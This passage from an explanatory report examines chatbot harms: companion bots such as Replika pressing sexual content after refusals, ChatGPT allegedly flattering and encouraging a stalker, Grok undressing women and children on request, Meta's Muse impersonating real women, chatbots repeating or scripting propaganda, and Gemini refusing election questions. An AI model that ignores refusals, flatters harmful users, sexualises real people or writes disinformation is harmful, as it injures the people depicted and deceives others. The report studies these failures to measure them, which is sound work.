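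Selection can push the figures higher still. About 48 per cent of the conversations in *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) are sexual. From 43,851 Replika snippets on Reddit, the researchers kept 2,123 that at least four AI models had flagged as unsafe. They also counted a conversation as unsafe if the user raised the sexual topic and the chatbot went along with it. The 48 per cent is therefore a share of the flagged conversations, and users may have welcomed much of the sexual content.

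Laboratory tests avoid the problem of users choosing what to post. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play a user and try to provoke ten models, each cast as a companion. The test covered 13 kinds of harm, including sexual misconduct and verbal abuse but also false information and simulated infidelity. The companions behaved harmfully in 9.80 per cent of one-turn conversations and 28.14 per cent of seven-turn conversations. The seven-turn rate differed widely between models. It was 5.39 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.91 per cent for Qwen3-32B, an older open-weight model.

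A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so the increase does not show that models behave worse as a conversation goes on. If every reply carried an independent 9.80 per cent risk, about 51 per cent of seven-turn conversations would contain a failure (1 − 0.902⁷), well above the actual rate. Checking only a chatbot's first reply would miss most of the conversations that go wrong, because the first reply was harmless in five out of six of the seven-turn conversations that contained a failure.

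| Study | What it counted | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namvarpour and colleagues | Complaints of sexual harassment by Replika | 2.3% | Negative reviews |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sexual misconduct by Replika | 4.7% | Excerpts posted by users |
| Zhang and colleagues | Verbal abuse by Replika | 1.9% | Excerpts posted by users |
| Chu and colleagues | Extreme content from either side | 26.78% | Dialogues posted by users |
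| Ren and colleagues | Sexual conversations | about 48% | Posted conversations that AI models had flagged |
| Liao and colleagues | Any of 13 harms | 28.14% | Seven-turn tests designed to provoke harm |

The results range from about 2 to 48 per cent mainly because the studies counted different things in different datasets. None of them measures the chance that an ordinary user will be abused. Chu and colleagues call for full chat histories volunteered by a representative group of users. Even then, researchers would need some sign that a sexual message was unwanted, such as a refusal.

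### Can a program harass anyone?

Harassment is usually deliberate, and a program may have no such intent. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot does not understand consent or social norms, whereas a human harasser consciously sets out to intimidate, offend or dominate. They still call Replika's behaviour harassment because they define the term by conduct and effect. They define AI-induced sexual harassment as unwelcome sexual behaviour by an AI system that violates a user's boundaries, causes distress or creates a hostile environment.

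Which definition is better depends on its purpose. A court deciding whether to punish someone has good reason to consider intent, and punishing software would be pointless. For protecting users, the effect matters more. If a user tells a chatbot to stop and it sends another explicit message, that message is unwanted whether or not anyone meant to send it.

A definition of harassment based only on effect would be too broad, since almost any remark can offend somebody, but considering whether the user has refused narrows it. Replika's users could type "no", downvote a reply or choose a non-romantic relationship, and sexual messages that continued after a user had done any of these were plainly unwelcome. The same messages would not be harassment if a subscriber had asked for erotic role-play.

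Users' reactions also support calling this harassment. Reviewers reported disgust, anger and fear, much as people do after harassment by a person. One described panic attacks and sleepless nights, and another said the app had traumatised them. Twenty-one said they were minors. The reviews are too short to show lasting harm, and some of the fear had other causes. Replika told some users that it was watching them through their cameras, and some reviewers were afraid of a person because they believed employees were typing the messages. Others knew they were talking to a program and still found its sexual remarks revolting.

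Human intent played some part too. Luka chose to sell erotic pictures through Replika, which also served people looking for a friend, though perhaps nobody at the company wanted the chatbot to ignore refusals. In the summer of 2024, Luka was still running adverts that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies.

The law can sometimes avoid the question of intent by treating the chatbot as a faulty product. Namvarpour and colleagues point to the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers AI systems and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proof of fault. A user who sued under it would need to show a defect and an injury, but not intent to harass.

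Calling the behaviour harassment is therefore reasonable, provided that the blame goes to the company that built and sold the chatbot.

### Users who abuse the chatbot

People also insult, threaten and sexually harass chatbots. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for such mistreatment. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models. A word list and OpenAI's moderation filter together flagged about 5 per cent of users' messages, but many of these asked for offensive text, such as a racist joke, rather than attacking the chatbot. After checking samples, the researchers estimated that 0.90 per cent of messages mistreated the chatbot, counting attempts to override its rules as well as insults. Visitors to the site often come to test a model's limits, so the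 rate may differ elsewhere.

Attempts to override the chatbot's rules were most common in the first message, while insults and threats became more common as conversations went on. The word list flagged 0.84 per cent of first messages and 1.25 per cent of twelfth messages for hostile language, although many of these flags were false alarms. Hostility followed 3.16 per cent of replies with an apology and 1.66 per cent of other replies. This does not necessarily mean that apologies provoke people, because a bad answer could lead to both the apology and the insult. In the sample that Zeng and colleagues checked, more than half of the genuine apologies came without a fix for the problem.

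Abuse aimed at a chatbot can reach other people if a developer trains a chatbot on hostile conversations, or if the chatbot copies the tone of a public thread, as Grok did.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, has also considered whether abuse could harm the model itself. In August 2025 it let two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end conversations in its consumer apps in rare cases of persistent abuse. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company said it was highly uncertain whether such models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. It presented the feature as an easy precaution in case the models' welfare can be harmed. Jackson (2025) reported in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect 'Model Welfare'* that the abuse includes requests for sexual material involving children and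 for information that would enable large-scale violence.

In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Claude showed a strong aversion to harmful tasks, according to AiNews' *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic*. This is weak evidence that abuse distresses the model, because developers train models to refuse such tasks.

The feature hardly restricts access, because it locks only the abusive conversation and the user can start a new one immediately or branch off from an earlier message. Starting a new conversation removes the hostile exchange from the model's input, as Microsoft's turn limit did for Bing. Claude is not meant to use the feature when someone shows signs of self-harm or crisis.

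## How do people use chatbots to harass others?

Chatbots can also hurt people who have never used them. In the best-documented American prosecutions of 2025 and 2026, one stalker turned to a chatbot for encouragement, another built chatbots that posed as a victim, and other harassers used AI to make sexual images. Mass-produced abusive messages were not the main use in these cases, though OpenAI feared them when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and today's chatbots could write threats by the thousand. This is not surprising, because anyone can type a threat in seconds, but few people can fake a convincing nude of a former partner by hand. Prosecutors may also miss machine-written abuse, since they can seldom tell from a short threatening message whether a chatbot wrote it.

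### Encouragement and planning

Brett Dadig, a would-be influencer from the Pittsburgh area, stalked and threatened 11 women from at least five states between May and November 2025. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). He pleaded guilty in March 2026. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, WPXI reported in *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

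ChatGPT encouraged and advised Dadig. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* quotes the indictment, which says he called the chatbot his "therapist" and "best friend". ChatGPT allegedly told him that his podcast was creating "haters", which meant money, that God's plan for him was to build a "platform", and that he might meet his future wife at a gym. By Dadig's account, it told him to keep messaging women and to go where the "wife type" gathers. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), prosecutors said he relied on a chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms, and then harassed them.

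Dadig made the threats himself, on his podcast, on social media and by phone. Much of the evidence about what ChatGPT said comes from his own account of their conversations, so Ward reported the encouragement as Dadig's claim in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior*. His guilty plea establishes that he stalked the women, but not exactly what the chatbot told him.

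If his account is roughly right, it fits a known weakness of chatbots called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. Court Watch notes that OpenAI had acknowledged this problem in GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, but restored the model after users objected to losing it. Advice to go to a gym to meet a partner is harmless for most people, but it was dangerous to give Dadig because several gyms had banned him and two women had obtained protection orders against him. A filter that checked each reply separately would have missed this danger and found only dating tips.

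Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida, used ChatGPT to plan the kidnapping, sexual assault and murder of an ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI alerted the FBI (Lopez, *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, 2026). He pleaded guilty in the stalking case (Colton, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, 2026) and received eight years' probation. OpenAI could not have alerted the FBI if Zhou had run an open-weight model on his own computer.

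### Chatbots that pose as a victim

James Florence, an information technology worker from Plymouth, Massachusetts, programmed at least three chatbots with one victim's name, image and personal details, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). The chatbots held sexually explicit conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her. Over 16 years, Florence harassed more than a dozen women he knew. A federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in July 2025.

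The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) reported that Florence harassed a university professor using chatbots that invited men to her home for sex. He used CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, which let people design their own chatbot characters and direct how they respond.

Florence did much the same to another woman without a conversational bot. He built a false profile of her on an interactive platform, describing her supposed sexual preferences and listing her home address. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign* adds that he also posed as his victims through fake accounts. He had to type the replies from those accounts himself, while the chatbots replied for him and could talk to several strangers at once as he slept. The chatbots therefore made this kind of harassment easier and more convincing, but Florence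 had begun harassing people by 2008, long before such chatbots existed.

Removing one account may not end this kind of abuse. Florence used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms. After his arrest, many of his victims still received threats from strangers who had seen what he posted.

Florence had to build his impersonators, but in November 2026 journalists at 404 Media reported that Muse, a general-purpose chatbot from Meta, would impersonate a real woman itself. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026) reports that Muse produced explicit role-play and images resembling real women, even when the women tested it themselves. Meta also drew criticism for an image feature that let users generate pictures of people with public Instagram accounts.

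An investigation like this can show that a chatbot will impersonate someone, but not how often users ask it to. A private role-play uses a woman's identity for sex without her consent, and the user can send her the transcript or share the pictures. Unlike in Florence's case, though, it does not send anyone to her door, and she may never learn of it. In both cases, a rule against sexual content or a rule against impersonating private individuals might help. The second rule would also cover a bot that gave out a woman's address without any sexual talk.

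### From four steps to one

Prosecutions involve sexual images more often than chatbots that impersonate people. In September 2026, James Strahler received 15 years in prison, the first sentence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. His crimes involved real and AI-generated explicit images and threats of violence, Cole reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). He had also pleaded guilty to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and his targets included former partners, according to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026). Prosecutors also charged a New York man over a months-long campaign against a Georgia college student that included AI-generated nudes and racist messages, according to WDEF's *New York man accused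 of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026). The charges were still unproven in June 2026.

Making and spreading a sexual deepfake used to take four steps. The harasser had to get a tool, get a photo, generate the image and publish it. Florence, for example, took photos from women's online accounts, altered them with AI or photo-editing software, and posted the results with the women's names and addresses. Around the end of December 2025, X gave its users a button for editing posted images with Grok. Users could also write to Grok's public account and ask it to alter a picture. This reduced the four steps to a single request:

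| Step | With separate tools | With Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| Get a tool | Find an image program or a nudification site | Grok was already part of X |
| Get a photo | Copy one from the victim's account | The photo was already in a post |
| Generate | Upload the photo and adjust the settings | Write a short request |
| Publish | Post the result from an account | Grok posted its reply in public |

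The requests could be as short as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", according to an AFP news agency report on SpaceDaily. Because Grok replied in public, the woman in the photo and her followers could see the altered version. Every reply also showed other users that the request worked and how to word it.

Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), by Conger, Freedman and Thompson for the New York Times, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. These totals include harmless pictures, and it is impossible to tell from them how much of the rise came from the tool being easier to use and how much from Musk's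 publicity.

Ease probably matters most for people who are not very determined. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey by Umbach, Henry and colleagues, which found that people who make sexual images of others with AI often regard it as a joke. The survey relied on self-reports, and offenders have a reason to call their conduct a joke. But someone acting on a whim is more likely to give up if making the image requires finding a website, uploading a photo and opening an account. Those steps would not so easily have deterred Florence, who kept going for 16 years.

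Combining the steps also gave X more control. With the older method, the tool, the photo and the finished image might each be on a different company's servers. On X, one group of companies owned the image tool, the account that published the images and the network that showed them, so it could block a request before anyone saw the result.

### How many sexualised images did Grok post?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X, or 190 a minute, in the 11 days from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. The Center, a British non-profit that researches online hate, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in that time. It classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, and applied that share to all 4.6 million.

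In the same sample the Center found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, or about 0.5 per cent. Multiplying by 231 gives its estimate of roughly 23,000. This figure is less precise than the 3 million because it depends on so few images, and another random sample might have contained 90 or 115. The standard error, which measures how much the share would typically vary between samples, is:

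√(0.00505 × 0.99495 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points

The 95 per cent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, is 0.41 to 0.60 per cent. That is equivalent to about 19,000 to 28,000 sexualised images of children among all the images on X. By the same calculation, the larger estimate of 3 million has a margin of only about 30,000 either side.

Classification errors could shift the 3 million much further. The Center used an AI tool to find the sexualised images and reported an F1 score of 95 per cent for it. An F1 score combines the share of flagged images that are truly sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flags. If the two shares were equal, false alarms and misses would cancel out and the count would be about right. If all the errors were false alarms, only about 90 per cent of the flagged images would be sexualised,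 and the true total would be about 2.7 million. If all the errors were misses, the true total would be about 3.3 million.

People checked the images of children that the AI-assisted search had found and confirmed that the person shown was clearly under 18. This should have removed most false alarms, but it could not recover images the search had missed, and it left out teenagers whose age was hard to judge, so the true number may be higher than 23,000. In one of these images, Grok had altered a child's "before-school selfie" to show her in a bikini. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the 101 images were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

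The larger uncertainty is about what the 3 million images depict. The Center counted an image as "sexualised" if it showed a photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, a sexual pose, or sexual fluids, so the category is much broader than nudity. The researchers did not look at users' requests or the original photos, so some of the images may show people who do not exist, who wanted the picture, or who were already wearing a bikini in the original. The estimate therefore does not measure how many sexual deepfakes were made or how many people were victims.

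For a separate estimate in The New York Times, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
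| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January |
| People counted | Men, women and children | Women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

The two estimates are compatible, because the newspaper left out men and meant its figure to be conservative. It is also useful that the newspaper found a similar scale, because the Center is not a neutral party. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But both the newspaper and the Center used AI to sort the images, and neither estimate shows how many of the people depicted had consented.

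Other counts vary even more. Genevieve Oh, a researcher cited by TechSpot (2026), calculated that 85 per cent of Grok's images were sexualised. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made material, looked specifically for images made without consent and found about one a minute in those it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called this figure conservative, and it is less than a hundredth of the Center's average rate. Much of the gap must come from what each group looked for and how many of Grok's images it saw, so one a minute is better read as a minimum.

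Even the minimum would mean more than 1,400 images a day. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The totals are not directly comparable, because a video usually takes more work than an image and the forum's videos fit a narrower definition of sexual content. All the estimates for Grok leave out images that users made privately. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child sexual abuse material, found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

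Images can be abusive without nudity. Grok put a bikini on the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, in one image, and complied with a request to add a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor. The Center's definition is so broad that the 3 million images may not all have been abusive, but counting only nudes would leave out images made to humiliate someone.

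### What victims report

Some of the women in Grok's pictures were actresses, musicians or politicians, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X. One replied "Immediately delete this" to an altered picture of herself on 5 January.

Some gamers retaliated against Caitlin Roper, an activist in Perth, Australia, after her organisation, Collective Shout, pressed payment companies to act against video games with rape and incest themes. According to Roper's account in *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'* (Delaney, 2026), over eight months people used Grok to undress her in pictures, made a pornographic video with her face, and generated images of her being tortured and murdered. She says they also sent rape and death threats and published her home address. A faked picture of a murder is a more credible threat when it comes from people who know where the target lives.

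Surveys give a better idea of how many people are affected, though they include all kinds of AI tools, not only chatbots. The largest recent one covered more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne led the research, which appeared in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reported in November that 7 per cent of those surveyed had experienced this abuse since turning 18. Someone had used AI to make or alter an intimate image of them without consent, had shared such an image, or had threatened to release one.

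Almost 87 per cent of victims said the abuse had affected their health, relationships, work or finances. Men were more than twice as likely as women to report the abuse (10.2 per cent against 3.8 per cent), but women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. Since the overall rate is midway between the two, the survey must have included about as many women as men, so the findings about women's reactions come from only about 140 women.

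The higher figure for men is surprising because most of the known victims in the court cases and the Grok episode were women. The survey also counted threats, which may have raised the figure for men, since blackmailers who demand money often target young men. Women may have been undercounted because those whose pictures circulate in private groups may never find out, and so can't report the abuse in a survey. Some men may also have counted crude jokes among friends. The published results don't test any of these explanations, but an Australian survey of teenagers found a similar pattern.

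Umbach, Henry and Beard's *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) reports that 22.6 per cent of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries said they had experienced image-based sexual abuse of any kind, with or without AI. Subtracting the 7 per cent from this figure would not give the amount of abuse without AI, because the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* lists Google's Trust & Safety research team as a partner in the project behind the newer survey, which produced the 7 per cent figure. Google sells AI image tools, so it has an interest in the subject, although the finding reflects badly on the industry.

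Adelaide University surveyed almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18 in early 2026. AI was involved in more than a quarter of the cases in which sexual images were shared without consent, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026). Girls experienced more online sexual abuse overall, but boys were more likely to be targeted when the abuse involved AI. At least one in 25 respondents had experienced AI-related sexual abuse before 18 or had a close friend who had. Several respondents may have been thinking of the same friend, so this figure is not a victimisation rate. In Britain, hundreds of under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves have said the images were faked or manipulated, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*.

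Some young victims also turn to chatbots for help. In the Australian survey, 18.7 per cent of those who had suffered online sexual abuse told an AI system about it, while 13.2 per cent told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline.

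## How much misinformation comes from chatbots, and does it persuade?

Chatbots produce false statements in three ways. They may answer a sincere question wrongly, repeat a falsehood that someone planted in the web pages they search, or write disinformation aimed at other people when a user asks for it. Published failure rates range from under 5 per cent to over 80 per cent, mainly because researchers mix these three cases in different proportions and count different faults.

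### Sincere questions, wrong answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC and European Broadcasting Union, 2025) reports how chatbots answered ordinary news questions in May and June 2025. Each of 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, chosen from ones that audiences had asked, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the chatbot had added. They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers.

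That figure includes faults other than misinformation. The most common, in 31 per cent of answers, was poor sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim, but a badly sourced answer can still be true. Significant problems with accuracy, including altered quotations, affected 20 per cent. Gemini also raised the total, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three chatbots. The broadcasters began each question by asking the chatbot to use their own material where possible, which gave it more chances to misattribute something. They also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

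The share of answers with a significant issue, leaving sourcing aside, varied widely by subject. It was 9 per cent for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47 per cent for the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing.

Newer models do well on plain facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports in six languages. Four scored above 90 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6 per cent. GPT-5 scored 85.0 per cent, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0 per cent. The multiple-choice format made the questions easier. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points.

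More than 70 per cent of the errors arose during the web search. The chatbot either found nothing relevant or based its answer on a related page with different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots used English-language sources that put the share at 10 to 12 per cent. Accuracy in Hindi was 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages.

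Chatbots did far worse when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some of the English questions. One question, for instance, asked about the six survivors of an avalanche when the article had described the nine dead. Grok 4 got 70 per cent of these questions right and GPT-5 only 19 per cent, barely better than guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. The researchers wrote these questions to mislead, and used only 100 per model, so the results show how badly a chatbot can do rather than how often it misleads people. But users misremember names and mix up events, and a chatbot that builds on the mistake will seem to confirm it.

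An average can also hide errors that matter a great deal to one person. Of the 1,497 errors in the February test, 67 attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, which is about one such error for every 190 answers. In the broadcasters' test, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio sketch as fact and altered one of the quotations. A private person can't correct such an error in front of millions of followers, as Musk can, and is probably more exposed to one, because the chatbots' searches failed most often on local details and little-known names.

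### Falsehoods planted in the sources

A chatbot with web search turns the user's question into a query, collects some pages and writes its answer from them. If nearly all the pages about a claim come from the people who invented it, the chatbot may repeat it. Propagandists can cause this by publishing the same claim many times. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false stories, reports in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that a group of sites called the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. That is an average of more than 17,000 articles per claim, far more than human readers would want but useful for filling search results.

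NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that ten chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24 per cent of the time, either repeating them or giving no answer. Failure rates also vary with the language of the question. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) put news questions to ten chatbots in seven languages and recorded failure rates above 50 per cent in Russian and Chinese.

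Chatbots did better in the newest test. In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, asked six chatbots about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to be right at the start, analyse the claim accurately and reach the correct conclusion. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

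NPR also ran the questions through four search engines. It counted a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, and by that measure search engines failed more often than chatbots. One of the four was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the search engines' failure rate. The AI summaries that appear above some search results did worse than both the search engines and the chatbots. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, and that many of the answers NPR marked as failures gave useful context and links. The first point is fair, because the test didn't measure how often people ask about propaganda.

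Chatbots can pick up false claims from ordinary sources as well as planted ones. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, found that six of 11 chatbots repeated the story as fact. The Telegraph, a British newspaper, had done the same. The airline denied the story in a notice on its website. A flight-tracking site also denied it when NewsGuard asked, though a chatbot could not have made that enquiry.

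Publishing a correction helps, though not reliably. NewsGuard says that chatbots begin to cite corrections as they appear. But when Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested several models that August, some repeated claims it had already debunked.

### What a NewsGuard score counts

NewsGuard's regular audits combine all three routes, though news reports often cite them as the rate at which chatbots spread falsehoods. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims in circulation and give each chatbot three prompts about every claim. One prompt asks neutrally whether the claim is true, another assumes that it is and asks for more, and the last asks the chatbot to produce propaganda. The analysts mark each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the claim with only a warning to be cautious counts as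 misinformation.

A chatbot that answered every sincere question correctly and obeyed every malicious request would therefore score 33 per cent. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported an average of more than 28 per cent for 11 chatbots in January 2026.

An audit of voice chatbots shows how much the malicious prompts can add. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested the spoken versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 20 false claims:

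| Type of prompt | Prompts | False responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or leading question | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Request for a script presenting the claim as true | 40 | 19 | 48% |
| All prompts | 120 | 27 | 23% |

More than two-thirds of the false responses came from the third of prompts in which the user asked for false content. In one such response, Gemini scripted a news item that named the immigration agent who shot Renée Good and falsely claimed he had trained with the Israeli military. Someone who heard the clip on social media would have no way of knowing that a user had asked for it.

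NewsGuard defends the malicious prompts by saying that real propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but not to average the results with those from sincere questions. The company also has a commercial interest in alarming figures. It supplies data to AI developers and has promoted its own AI news product by saying that leading models spread false claims 35 per cent of the time.

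### Did fewer refusals mean more falsehoods?

The 35 per cent figure is from August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. In that time, developers gave chatbots live web search, and the chatbots stopped declining to discuss the news, with non-responses falling from 31 per cent to zero. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) presents the rise in false claims as a trade-off for the fall in non-responses.

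The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that correct answers also became more common, rising from 51 to 65 per cent. For every 100 prompts, chatbots gave 31 fewer non-responses, 14 more correct answers and 17 more falsehoods.

About half of the increase came from the chatbots responding to more prompts. In August 2024 they responded to 69 per cent of prompts and repeated a falsehood in 18 per cent, so about 26 per cent of their answers were false (18 ÷ 69). If they had responded to every prompt at that same error rate, the overall figure would have risen from 18 to 26 per cent. The other half of the increase reflects a higher error rate per answer. Web search could be the cause, if it gave the chatbots unreliable pages, but the questions they used to decline were probably harder too.

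The doubling also depends on which months are compared. In the first audit, in July 2024, 90 of 300 responses (30 per cent) repeated a falsehood, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a rate of 20 per cent a year later.

| Audit | False | Non-response | Debunked | False share of actual answers |
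|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Comparing two single months of NewsGuard's tests can't establish whether chatbots are becoming more or less truthful. They seem to have become much less truthful from August to August, but the false share of their answers halved from July to July. NewsGuard uses new claims each time, and one unusually convincing story can draw false answers from most of the chatbots at once, so 300 responses about ten claims provide much less information than responses to 300 separate questions would.

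Turning web search off gives a cleaner test of its effect, because the model and the questions stay the same. When Suzgun and colleagues did this, accuracy on American and Canadian news fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, so search made chatbots far more accurate about events that reliable outlets had covered. The researchers did not test claims that only propagandists had written about, where search would find little besides propaganda. The BBC's results also count against a simple trade-off between answering more questions and answering them accurately. Between its first study and the international one, refusals fell from 3 to 0.5 per cent, and the share of answers to the BBC with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent.

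A developer may be able to keep the benefit of search by choosing which sources a chatbot uses. Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none of the false claims in the voice audit, and the company credited its agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters, more than 200 local newspapers and others. Blachez and colleagues could not confirm this explanation because Amazon does not disclose how all its safeguards work.

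Chatbots kept refusing questions on some subjects longer than on others. Ahead of the 2024 elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering many election questions and told users to try its search engine. This prevented both true and false answers about candidates and voting rules. The BBC and EBU's guide for developers lists refusing legitimate news questions as a fault. Whether a refusal protects voters depends on where they look next. NPR found search engines less reliable than chatbots on state propaganda, so linking to the official election authority would be safer than suggesting a web search.

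### Persuading someone who has agreed to talk

People who ask a chatbot for disinformation usually want to change other people's minds. OpenAI has worried about this use since GPT-2, and developers now remove accounts they link to influence operations. Experiments show that chatbots can persuade people who are talking to them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about a total of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation in which the model argued for an assigned side. Conversations lasted up to ten turns and typically took nine minutes. The researchers compared participants with a control group that had no such conversation. The most persuasive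 model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.76 points on average.

Much of this effect did not require a conversation. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by about 7 points, while talking with the same model moved them by about 10.5. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original change.

Models were most persuasive when they offered facts, or claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to use information and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the researchers simply told it to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have feared, added less than half a point. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 when given other instructions.

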